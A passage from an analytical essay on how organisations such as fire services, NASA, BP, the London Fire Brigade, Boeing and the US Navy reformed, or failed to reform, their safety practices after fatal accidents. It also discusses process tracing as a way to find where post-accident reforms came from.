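That ranking depends on how the researchers grouped the comments. The culture category combined five topics, including whether people feel safe to speak up and whether managers enforce procedures. Fatigue was the most common single topic, with 23 mentions, while the largest topic within culture had 18. The request also gave safety culture as an example, which probably prompted some respondents to mention it. The exercise is a fair guide to what interested people want investigated, but it was not meant to establish what kills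 firefighters.

The most useful result from Haas and colleagues may be their suggestion that investigators ask a department for a summary of any culture surveys it carried out before the death, or else run a short survey or put similar questions to witnesses. The earlier surveys are much better evidence, because answers given after the death partly reflect grief. The researchers warn that a single survey may misrepresent a culture that has been gradually changing. A recent NIOSH report recommended that managers develop and enforce procedures to prevent safety shortcuts, so investigation practice may already be changing.

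### National targets and the number of deaths

The US fire service also tried to change its culture nationally. In 2004 the first National Fallen Firefighter Summit produced 16 "life safety initiatives". The first was to define and advocate the need for cultural change on safety, according to a FireRescue1 article by the facilitator of the group that wrote it. The US Fire Administration, a federal agency, and the National Fallen Firefighters Foundation hoped the initiatives would cut firefighter deaths by 25% within five years and 50% within ten, according to Fire Engineering's *Firefighter Safety*.

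Eleven years later, the U.S. Fire Administration and the fire chiefs' association published another report, the *National Safety Culture Change Initiative*, which aimed to provide "a basic understanding" of fire-service culture. It concentrated on medical screening, vehicle safety and managing risk at incidents. Better screening and safer vehicles could save many lives, because heart attacks and crashes kill firefighters too, but both efforts could succeed without changing how anybody behaves inside a burning building.

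Brauer wrote in 2016 that the number of firefighters who die each year had stayed "relatively unchanged" for three decades, despite fewer fires, fewer trapped civilians and better protective equipment. This is hard to reconcile with a halving by 2014. In 2023, 89 firefighters died from injuries, heart attacks, strokes or aneurysms within 24 hours of duty, 73 of them while on duty, according to figures that Haas and colleagues cite.

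These numbers don't show that the culture stayed the same, because the totals also depend on which deaths are counted and on chance. Counting only the 73 firefighters who died on duty, rather than all 89, lowers the total by 18%. That is most of the reduction set by the original five-year target, even though it prevents no deaths. If about 90 firefighters die in an average year and the deaths are independent, two consecutive years will differ by 20 or more about one time in seven, even if the underlying risk is constant. The deaths aren't fully independent, since one shop fire can kill nine firefighters.

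Chance has less effect on death counts over a decade, but other influences on them can change in that time. An ageing workforce would have more heart attacks. Fewer fires mean that firefighters face danger less often but also get less practice. Deaths could stay level because culture improved while the workforce became less healthy, or because neither changed. The initiatives were national, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, as with American reactors after Three Mile Island.

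Safety climate surveys are a more direct measure. Geczik, Davis and colleagues write that climate scores predict firefighters' injuries, burnout and compliance with safety procedures. In their study, company officers, who supervise crews directly, scored well in every kind of department. Scores for management's commitment to safety, however, declined in departments with paid, full-time firefighters. The researchers suggest that senior managers in large departments need better ways to communicate that safety is a priority.

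## Organisations that had a second disaster

Most of the evidence on what fire departments changed after a death comes from people who carried out the changes or worked under them. When an organisation has a second disaster, outside investigators can demand documents, question witnesses and check whether it did what it promised after the first. This has happened at NASA, BP, the London Fire Brigade and Boeing. The second inquiries show in detail how reforms can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

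### The reforms that nobody investigates

Suppose 100 organisations each have a disaster. Sixty reform well, and each then has a 5% chance of another disaster in the next 20 years. Forty reform badly, and each has a 30% chance. We would expect three second disasters among the sixty and twelve among the forty. Only those fifteen organisations would be investigated again, and someone who studied only them would find that 80% had reformed badly, although 60 of the original 100 had reformed well.

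The sample also over-represents large organisations. BP ran refineries, pipelines and oil wells in many countries, so it had far more chances to have two disasters than a company with one plant and the same safety culture.

Investigators also work with hindsight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan warns in *System Effects* that hindsight draws attention to whatever failed, while the mistakes that a reform prevented tend to go unnoticed.

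A second disaster has three common explanations. The organisation may have drawn too narrow a lesson from the first one. It may have made the right changes, then cut their funding and authority when money and time were short. Or the two accidents may have had unrelated causes, so that even a perfect response to the first would not have prevented the second. Each explanation leaves different evidence. If the lesson was too narrow, investigators should find that the reforms are still running but address the wrong problem. If the reforms lost their funding or authority, investigators should find dated decisions that removed it.

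### NASA after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed, described NASA's safety system as "silent". It found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer already knew the joint was not working as designed and had come to accept the risk.

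The commission asked for a new joint, a launch rate that matched NASA's resources, and an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA flew again after 32 months. In some respects it did more than the commission had asked. For example, it reviewed every item on its list of critical parts and let working engineers take part in the whole pre-launch review.

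On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and managers had come to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) compares NASA before and after the Challenger disaster and concludes that the causes of the institutional failure behind it "have not been fixed".

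| What NASA did after Challenger | What the Columbia board found |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety office at headquarters | The office still existed but had never had direct authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, and the programmes they checked paid for them. |
| Moved control of the shuttle from Houston to headquarters | NASA moved it back in 1996. |
| Hired more safety staff | NASA cut them again in the 1990s and relied more on contractors. |
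| Began to track trends in technical problems | NASA had no systematic way of doing this by 2003, and was slow to produce trend data when the board asked. |
| Promised to put safety before the schedule | Deadlines for building the space station had brought the pressure back. |

The erosion began in 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, when NASA set out to save 3 to 5% of the shuttle budget every year for five years. According to the board, this was partly due to a feeling that the agency had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built a bloated safety programme. By 1994 NASA had cut operating costs by 21%. Over the decade before Columbia, the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and the number of civil servants working on the shuttle at headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

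Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, objected that returning control to Houston would restore the flawed structure from before Challenger. NASA's administrator listened to him several times but moved control anyway, and O'Connor resigned. In 1995 an engineer at Kennedy Space Center wrote to President Clinton that the cuts were the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. The same year, an advisory committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended cutting the safety organisation "without reducing safety".

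The cuts were more defensible at the time than they look now. Some inspections after a disaster are probably redundant, and nobody had a good way to tell which checks mattered. An outside review in 1994 concluded that NASA had made its savings mainly through efficiency. By 2000 NASA itself had concluded that the cuts had gone too far, and it started hiring again.

The safety office is a different kind of failure because NASA never gave it the recommended authority to overrule others, rather than letting that authority erode. A list of completed reforms would have correctly included the new safety office at headquarters, but would not have shown that this authority was missing.

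One of the reforms may have made things worse. After Challenger, NASA began labelling problems "in-family" if they were within its previous experience and "out-of-family" if they weren't, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. Foam strikes had happened many times, so they counted as in-family and received less attention.

The number of reforms also made people feel safe. A senior NASA official told Congress in September 2001 that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. Up to and including Columbia, the program had one loss in 25 flights before the reforms and one in 88 after them. Chance could explain that difference. If the risk had been identical on all 113 flights, at least one of the two losses would have fallen in the first 25 about 40% of the time.

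Vaughan thinks the Rogers Commission also drew too narrow a lesson. It mostly blamed managers for failing to pass on information, so NASA moved or retired those managers and rewrote the procedures. The Commission treated schedule pressure as something NASA's leaders had brought on themselves, and left out the White House and Congress, which had approved ambitious goals without paying for them. NASA then had no reason to think its culture needed attention, and it had no power over the budget. Vaughan accepts that some of the later decay may have been ordinary forgetting, but says nobody can know how much.

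Vaughan's account and the board's are not independent. She had studied Challenger for years before she joined the board's staff, and *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how the inquiry came to use her theory by analogy with the earlier accident. The parallels may still be real, and the budget cuts and the move back to Houston are documented. But a board that had started from another theory might have listed more differences between the two accidents.

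The original reforms might also not have saved Columbia, even if fully funded. Before Challenger, some engineers had written a series of increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, but the board found no similar series about foam. An independent safety office can stop a launch only if someone in it believes there is a danger, and hardly anyone at NASA seems to have thought foam was dangerous until it hit the wing. After that, many engineers were worried but their managers discounted their concerns, so an office with authority would probably have helped most in those last two weeks.

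### NASA after Columbia

The Columbia board told NASA to change its culture but gave little guidance on how. In December 2003, NASA advertised for a contractor to find and remove its cultural problems. According to Vaughan, the agency gave bidders about three weeks, later extended by ten days, and wanted data showing cultural change within six months. Vaughan points out the irony of NASA setting another deadline when it had been told to change a deadline-driven culture. The winning firm ran a survey that 40% of staff answered, and recast the board's findings as a problem of communication and decision-making.

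The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew. The next comparable test of NASA's culture came in June 2024, when two astronauts flew Boeing's Starliner capsule to the space station on its first crewed mission. Five thrusters failed during the approach, temporarily leaving the capsule without full control. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the category that also includes Challenger and Columbia. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one employee who told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Wattles's *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* (2026) reports that NASA had at first let the programme responsible for the flight investigate itself.

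The complaints sound very much like those of 2003, but the Type A label makes the events seem more alike than they are. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that any mishap costing more than $2 million is Type A, and that the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, was careful not to equate this one with the shuttle disasters. In 2003, managers decided that the foam strike was no threat to the crew, whereas in 2024 NASA decided that the damaged capsule might be unsafe, sent it home empty, and kept the astronauts in orbit for 286 days until they could return on another spacecraft. That was probably the most important decision of the mission, and NASA made it cautiously, but it was easier than it would have been in 2003 because a second kind of capsule was already flying to the station.

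### BP after Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with liquid hydrocarbons. The liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion Investigation* (2025). Many of the victims were in or near work trailers beside the stack.

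BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had paid attention to personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, and had taken its declining injury rate as a sign that its process safety was good too. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. The panel recommended stronger leadership on process safety and an independent expert to monitor progress for five years. BP accepted the recommendations.

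In October 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a record fine of $87 million, largely because it thought BP had failed to correct hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP disputed this but later paid $50.6 million to settle that part of the case. Four years after the explosion killed 15 people, repairs at the refinery were still behind, even with a monitor in place. BP seems to have only partly carried out the changes it promised, rather than making them and then letting them lapse.

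Six months later, BP's Macondo well blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon. The rig's crew had described their safety culture fairly favourably a few weeks earlier. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and the rig's owner were aboard, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Baker's panel had warned BP against judging safety this way, but its remit covered only refineries. An organisation can learn a lesson thoroughly in one division while another, with its own managers and engineers, carries on as before.

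The well was also about six weeks behind schedule and tens of millions of dollars over budget. Schedule pressure may well have contributed to the blowout, but it can't have weakened the Baker reforms on the rig, because those reforms had hardly reached it.

The deaths at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, are harder to explain as the result of drawing too narrow a lesson, because Toledo was one of the five refineries that Baker's panel had examined. On 20 September 2022, during an emergency, liquid naphtha escaped from a pressurised vessel and formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died. The property damage was about $597 million, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024). Chemistry World reported that the operators had faced more than 3,700 alarms in the previous 12 hours, or about five a minute. BP had investigated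 a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but added no new safeguards.

The CSB linked the two accidents in a digest for the twentieth anniversary of Texas City. It repeated a lesson from its Toledo investigation, that companies need a system to make sure they learn from earlier incidents. Its example of a recurring failure was the overflow of process vessels, which is how the Texas City disaster began.

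Still, one fatal fire in 15 years across five refineries (BP sold two of them in 2013) doesn't show that BP's refineries were as dangerous as they had been in 2005. They may have been much safer. The 2019 investigation is stronger evidence against BP, because the company investigated a warning and changed nothing that would have prevented the fire.

### The London Fire Brigade after Lakanal House

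The two London disasters were of the same kind. On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of flats in south London, killed six people, three of them children. British fire services normally advise residents of a tower block to stay in their flats unless the fire reaches them, because concrete walls and floors should contain a fire. At Lakanal House the fire spread between flats, while control-room staff kept telling callers to stay where they were.

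The coroner wrote to the brigade in 2013. She recommended training incident commanders better, including in how to anticipate a fire spreading beyond one flat, and reviewing how control-room staff handle calls from people who are trapped. Both recommendations were highly relevant to the brigade's second disaster.

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower reached the building's combustible cladding and climbed to the roof in under half an hour. Seventy-two people died. The brigade kept advising residents to stay put until 2.47 a.m., almost two hours after the first crews arrived. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first report, in 2019, concluded that commanders could have ordered an evacuation between about 1.30 and 1.50 and that this would probably have saved lives. It also found that the control room had repeated mistakes made during the Lakanal House fire.

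After the earlier fire, the brigade had reviewed its response and rewritten its policy on calls from trapped people, but behaviour mostly hadn't changed. Control-room staff didn't get the regular training they needed to apply the policy, and commanders had no training in recognising when a building had failed and needed to be evacuated.

In its final report, in September 2024, the inquiry blamed a chronic lack of effective management and leadership at the brigade, together with too much emphasis on process. It concluded that the Lakanal House fire should have alerted the brigade to its weaknesses, and that senior officers had been complacent. Budget cuts are a less convincing explanation. The brigade closed ten fire stations in 2014, but the closures had little to do with what went wrong in the control room. Training a few dozen operators and several hundred commanders to know when to abandon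 one piece of advice would also have cost little compared with running a fire station.

Commanders at Grenfell needed to notice that the fire was spreading from flat to flat, as another had eight years earlier, and to have a plan for that. This didn't require them to foresee the combustible cladding. Dany Cotton, the commissioner in 2017, compared training for such a fire to training for a space shuttle landing on a London skyscraper. Her argument was roughly that no brigade could have trained for Grenfell, because nobody should wrap a tower in combustible panels. The argument has some merit, and the people who made, sold and approved the panels bear far more responsibility for the deaths than the brigade does.

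The brigade has improved since 2017, but slowly. In 2019 inspectors criticised it for taking too long to make changes. Cotton left that December, and Andy Roe, the officer who had finally withdrawn the advice to stay put at Grenfell, replaced her. Inspectors placed the brigade under closer monitoring in December 2022, shortly after an independent review found widespread racism and misogyny. They ended the closer monitoring in March 2024. By then the brigade had new procedures for evacuating tower blocks and smoke hoods for residents to wear on the way out.

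A fire in Dagenham in August 2024 may be the best sign of changed behaviour. Cladding on a block of flats burned at night, crews helped to evacuate more than 80 people, and nobody died. This was one fire in a much lower building, and residents raised the alarm quickly, so it proves little by itself. It is still relevant because it shows what commanders did on the night.

### Boeing after two crashes

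On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing began work on a software fix and meanwhile sent airlines a bulletin reminding pilots of an existing procedure that would counteract the problem.

The planes kept flying, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. This is the clearest of these cases of an organisation learning a narrow lesson, because Boeing had treated the first crash as something that better-informed pilots could handle, and the second came too soon for any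 lessons to have faded.

After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months and Boeing's chief executive lost his job. Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee. The company created a central safety organisation, made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each business, and encouraged staff to report concerns.

Congress ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel did most of its work in 2023, before the next accident, which makes its evidence unusually valuable because hindsight couldn't have influenced that work. It reported in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found that the new structures existed, but that senior managers and ordinary employees saw the safety culture very differently. Procedures changed so often that they confused staff. The new reporting lines had made it harder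 for managers to retaliate against engineers who did safety work on the FAA's behalf, but managers could still do so through pay and the order of layoffs.

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died, partly because the seat next to the hole was empty. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets, and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the opening, so no inspector checked the plug. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA for not dealing with repeated problems of this kind.

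The missing bolts were unrelated to the flight-control software involved in the crashes. Boeing's reforms after the crashes dealt mainly with design and engineering, and even if carried out perfectly, they might not have reached the mechanics fixing rivets in Renton. But if Boeing had asked in 2019 where else schedule pressure was overriding objections, it might have looked at the factory, where people had complained for years about rushed and out-of-order work.

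After the blowout, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, which suggests that it had seen some improvement. Boeing's space division is in a worse position. Boeing said in February 2026 that it had made "significant cultural changes" in the Starliner team since the 2024 flight, according to Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test*. But Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that the capsule won't carry astronauts until 2028, because it still needs safety redesigns that will take months or years. The delay may be because Boeing has become more careful, because the capsule was in very bad shape, or both.

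### Which explanation fits

Loss of funding and authority explains NASA's second disaster better than it explains any other organisation's. The dates of the cuts are known, people warned about them at the time, and the board could trace some of their effects. We would also expect this pattern from the measurements of drug companies. UT Austin News lists complacency, reorganisation, investor pressure and new leaders among the reasons companies forget, and NASA had all of these if Congress counts as an investor.

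Learning too narrow a lesson explains Boeing's second crash, BP's failure to apply the Baker report offshore, and part of NASA's case. It doesn't explain Toledo, or London, where the coroner identified the problem and the brigade still didn't train people to deal with it. Those two look like a fourth possibility, in which the organisation accepts the right lesson but never fully carries it out. NASA's safety office is another example. This may be the most common failure, since organisations announce changes long before they finish them, and public attention has usually moved on by the time anyone could check.

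It is hard to rule out that an organisation's two disasters had unrelated causes, because whether they look related depends on how abstractly we describe them. An O-ring and a piece of foam are very different objects, but both can be described as "a known defect that managers had learned to live with". At that level, almost any two disasters look alike. Taylor and colleagues found the same weaknesses behind disasters in very different industries, so NASA's two disasters would probably have looked somewhat alike even if they had happened at different agencies. The parallel at NASA is convincing because it is more specific. In both cases engineers recorded a departure from the design, the shuttle came back safely, and the safe return became the argument for flying again. The link between MCAS and the missing bolts is much weaker.

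### Submarines after the Thresher

The US Navy, by contrast, is widely credited with a reform that lasted. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst. Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies that a submarine can keep the sea out and resurface if it floods.

The Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The Columbia board studied the programme as a model for NASA. It found that exceptions to SUBSAFE requirements are rare, and that a separate organisation, relatively immune to budget pressure, checks that submarines meet them. The Navy also trains people extensively on its own lost submarines, whereas NASA had not used its past accidents to teach new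 engineers.

The Navy's record is a little less impressive than it sounds. The Navy lost the Scorpion with 99 people in 1968, but the record excludes that loss because the Navy had put off the work needed to certify the submarine. Nobody knows for certain why it sank, so the full programme might not have saved it. Many of the 16 earlier losses were primitive boats from the 1910s and 1920s, and later submarines would have been safer even without reform. The board also looked for organisations to contrast with NASA, which favoured those with good safety records, and it spent far less time on the Navy's weaknesses than on NASA's.

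Even so, more than half a century without losing a submarine is probably not just luck. A fleet that lost one submarine every ten years on average would have less than a 1% chance of getting from 1968 to 2026 without another loss. Better design must account for some of the improvement, but the requirements, inspectors and training are also still in place, even though everyone who set them up has retired.

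SUBSAFE has lasted, perhaps because its lesson was narrow. It covers little beyond flooding and recovery, so inspectors can check things like the paperwork for a pipe joint instead of trying to certify attitudes. Its limits showed in January 2005, when the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died of his injuries, but the hull held and the submarine got home. SUBSAFE had worked as intended, but it had never covered planning a safe route.

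The board's other naval example raises a different doubt, about whether disasters are needed to change safety culture. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme had never had a reactor accident. Since 1996 it had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people, and some senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session shortly before the board reported.

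## Where post-accident reforms came from

The most direct way to find the origin of a post-accident reform is to read documents from before the accident to see who was already asking for the change, who was refusing it, and how close it was to happening. Political scientists call this method "process tracing". They use dated evidence to reconstruct how one event led to another, and at each step they ask what they would expect to find if a rival explanation were true.

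### How process tracing works

The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera named some of these tests. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out. The imaginary fire chief, whose council refused him a safety officer until a firefighter died, provides an example. If the death gave him the idea, his earlier budget requests can't mention a safety officer. They do, so that explanation fails. If they hadn't, it would have passed the test, but the chief might still have had the idea before the death and never written it down.

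In a "smoking-gun test", finding a piece of evidence strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find it does little to weaken that explanation. For example, a letter from a council member telling a friend that he was always against the plan but couldn't vote no after the funeral would be strong evidence that the death changed his vote. Failing to find such a letter would mean little, because hardly anyone writes them.

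Almost any reform has an earlier version somewhere, so the date of the first proposal matters less than whether the proposal was advancing just before the accident. A bill already halfway through parliament might have passed anyway. But if a regulator rejected an idea for 15 years and then accepted it a few months after a disaster, the disaster probably caused the change.

The seven cases below are famous partly because an accident and a reform came close together. They can show what an accident contributed to a reform, but not what share of all reforms accidents cause.

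### Confidential reporting by pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. They reported it through their company's new anonymous reporting scheme, and United warned its other pilots and the FAA. But there was no accepted way to pass the warning to pilots at other airlines.

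By April 1976 the United States had a national system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, that lets pilots and controllers report mistakes and hazards in confidence. The FAA pays for it and agrees not to punish most of the mistakes reported. NASA runs it because it has no power to discipline anyone.

NASA has published two accounts of where the idea for the reporting system came from. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, from about 2002, describes the crash and the near miss and then concludes, "Thus was born the idea of a national aviation incident reporting system," which would make the crash the cause. But *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) calls the crash only the "precipitating event" and mentions the many years of effort it took for the idea to take root.

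The 1996 version is closer to the truth. In November 1966 Bobbie Allen, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety bureau, told a seminar in Madrid that fear of punishment was keeping a huge amount of incident information out of use. He suggested a reporting system that would remove personal details. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of whether nuclear plants could copy the aviation scheme, reports that the FAA tried something similar in the late 1960s. The agency invited pilots to report near collisions and promised not to punish them, but few pilots trusted the promise. Private and company schemes met the same fear, and these efforts were more or less dormant by the time of the crash.

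That makes the crash a trigger. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended a reporting system, and the FAA started one in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Pilots distrusted it, as they had distrusted the FAA's scheme in the 1960s. The FAA had let that scheme fade, but this time it looked for a neutral organisation to take over and signed an agreement with NASA by August. The crash seems to have made the FAA keep trying after the first attempt failed, though it supplied neither the idea of a reporting system nor the solution to pilots' distrust.

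The main argument against giving the crash much credit is that the United States might have had a similar reporting system a few years later without it. Britain's regulator had proposed compulsory incident reporting in October 1972, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. That proposal may itself have been prompted by a disaster, since it came less than four months after an airliner crashed at Staines, near Heathrow, and killed 118 people. NASA also had a programme of interviews with pilots, and *Crew Resource Management Critical Essays* traces the US reporting system to that programme.

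Pilots did at least become more willing to report problems. Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to about 32,000 by 1997. This increase can't show that flying became safer, because people who trust a system report more of what goes wrong.

### Crew resource management

NASA's interest in pilots' mistakes also led to crew resource management, which trains cockpit crews to work together. It teaches captains to listen to junior colleagues and teaches those colleagues to speak up.

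People usually trace crew resource management, which trains flight crews to communicate and work as a team, to two crashes. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain had started his takeoff without clearance. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, his flight engineer asked whether the other plane was off the runway, and the captain replied with an emphatic yes. Then, on 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. Others in the cockpit had mentioned the fuel but hadn't pressed the point.

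In June 1979 the NTSB recommended that airlines train crews in "flightdeck resource management", and NASA held a workshop on the subject the same month. From those dates alone, the crashes appear to have produced the idea.

But John Lauber, a NASA psychologist, had already been studying communication in cockpits for several years. He and two colleagues reviewed jet airliner accidents from 1968 to 1976, all before Tenerife, and found more than 60 in which poor teamwork had played a significant part. Another NASA researcher, Pat Ruffell Smith, put airline crews in a simulator and found that they reacted very differently to the same problems. He recommended special training in leadership and resource management. NASA published his study in January 1979, so it can't have been a response to a crash four weeks earlier.

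Later accounts often get the order of events wrong, so process tracing needs dated documents. For example, *Crew Resource Management Critical Essays* presents Ruffell Smith's study as a response to six years of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the system had been running for less than three years when the study came out.

Helmreich, a social psychologist, wrote that NASA's research had made a strong case for understanding and improving how crews manage their resources. But nobody had a tested course. United, whose plane had crashed at Portland, launched the first comprehensive programme in the United States in 1981, borrowing heavily from corporate management training. The programme included psychological tests and games unrelated to flying, and pilots dismissed it as charm school, according to Psych Safety's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial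 Aviation*. This resembles Cohen and colleagues' garbage can model, since the management course existed before anyone thought of giving it to pilots.

The crashes were a trigger for the training, but probably a weak one. The FAA did not require it for pilots at all major airlines until 1998. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) acknowledged that, in the ten years after the workshop, people had often asked whether the training worked. The best evidence that a crash mattered is that United was the first airline to adopt the training, though an airline with a recent crash may also have been the one that most obviously needed it.

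Accidents were still important to the development of crew resource management. Many crashes together may have caused it, though no single one did. Lauber's review was a study of about 60 accidents, and without them there would have been much less to study.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Much of the argument since then has been about equipment called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and civilian aircraft must carry it in crowded airspace. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting. ADS-B In picks up those broadcasts and alerts pilots to nearby aircraft, but civilian aircraft don't have to carry it.

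The NTSB had asked for better equipment for decades. Its chair, Homendy (2026), told senators in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that the board first called for a collision-avoidance system in all civil aircraft after a 1969 collision in Indiana killed 83 people. Requiring one took about two more decades and an act of Congress, passed in 1987, the year after another collision killed 82 people in Cerritos, California. In 2008, the board urged the FAA to adopt ADS-B In. It did so again after a 2019 collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

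The FAA had gone 17 years, from 2008 to 2024, without adopting this proposal to require ADS-B In. From that record alone, a standard rule of thumb for events that have never happened would put the chance of adoption at 1 in 19 in the following year (one divided by the number of years plus two) and about 36% within ten years. This estimate is crude because it treats every year as alike, but it suggests that without the collision, the requirement would more likely than not have taken at least another decade.

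The equipment also addresses part of what went wrong in the accident. Homendy said that ADS-B In would have warned the helicopter's pilots 48 seconds before the collision, when in fact they got no warning, and the jet's crew 59 seconds before it instead of 19.5. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting its position, so the jet would presumably have relied on ground stations, which can relay positions from radar. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reported that an Army investigation released in October 2026 found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". A cockpit alert is only the last of those layers.

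The FAA made some changes without waiting for a law, while Congress has been much slower to act. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport and stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In. That same month, Congress passed a defence act that widened the exemptions allowing military aircraft not to broadcast their position (DLA Piper, 2026). The House took up the ROTOR Act on 24 February 2026 under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority (NATA, *Congressional Update*, 2026). The bill fell one vote short after the Pentagon withdrew its support (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz with families*).

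The House then passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10, according to the Aircraft Electronics Association's *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*. Its sponsors said it addressed all 50 recommendations the NTSB had made after the collision. The NTSB disagreed that the bill as first proposed did so. That version called for "collision mitigation" technology, but the board said it wasn't familiar with any such technology and wanted aircraft to avoid collisions rather than mitigate them.

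In November 2026 negotiators from the two chambers agreed in principle that any aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out should also carry ADS-B In. In early December they still hadn't settled what military aircraft must do, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. No law had passed by then, almost two years after the collision.

If the law passes, the collision will have been a trigger. The FAA still hadn't required ADS-B In on its own, but the collision led Congress to take the decision away from the agency and gave the NTSB the victims' families as allies. Birkland expected focusing events to work this way. The evidence against crediting the collision alone is that the effort nearly failed despite the 67 deaths, and that reaching even a deal took 22 months of lobbying.

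### Three Mile Island and the industry's inspectorate

A similar incident preceded the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes, someone realized what was happening and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and it was not damaged.

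Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both plants' reactors, understood the danger. One of them, Bert Dunn, wrote in February 1978 that the company should tell operators not to cut the emergency water in these circumstances. The company still hadn't sent its customers that instruction 13 months later, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators there made the same mistake. Their reactor had been near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

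The two events are unusually good evidence about what an accident adds beyond its technical lesson. They involved the same valve and the same misreading, so that lesson was almost the same. The first led to internal memos, while the whole industry reorganised after the second. The information was available in 1977, so the damage and the fear that followed it must explain the difference.

By the end of 1979 the American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades confidential, but it shows them to the chief executives of the other utilities, who can put pressure on the worst performers. Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the executives realised after the accident that a meltdown at any one plant could finish the whole industry. Before the accident,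 Rees found, many utilities had run reactors much as they ran coal plants, and had taken little interest in how other utilities ran theirs.

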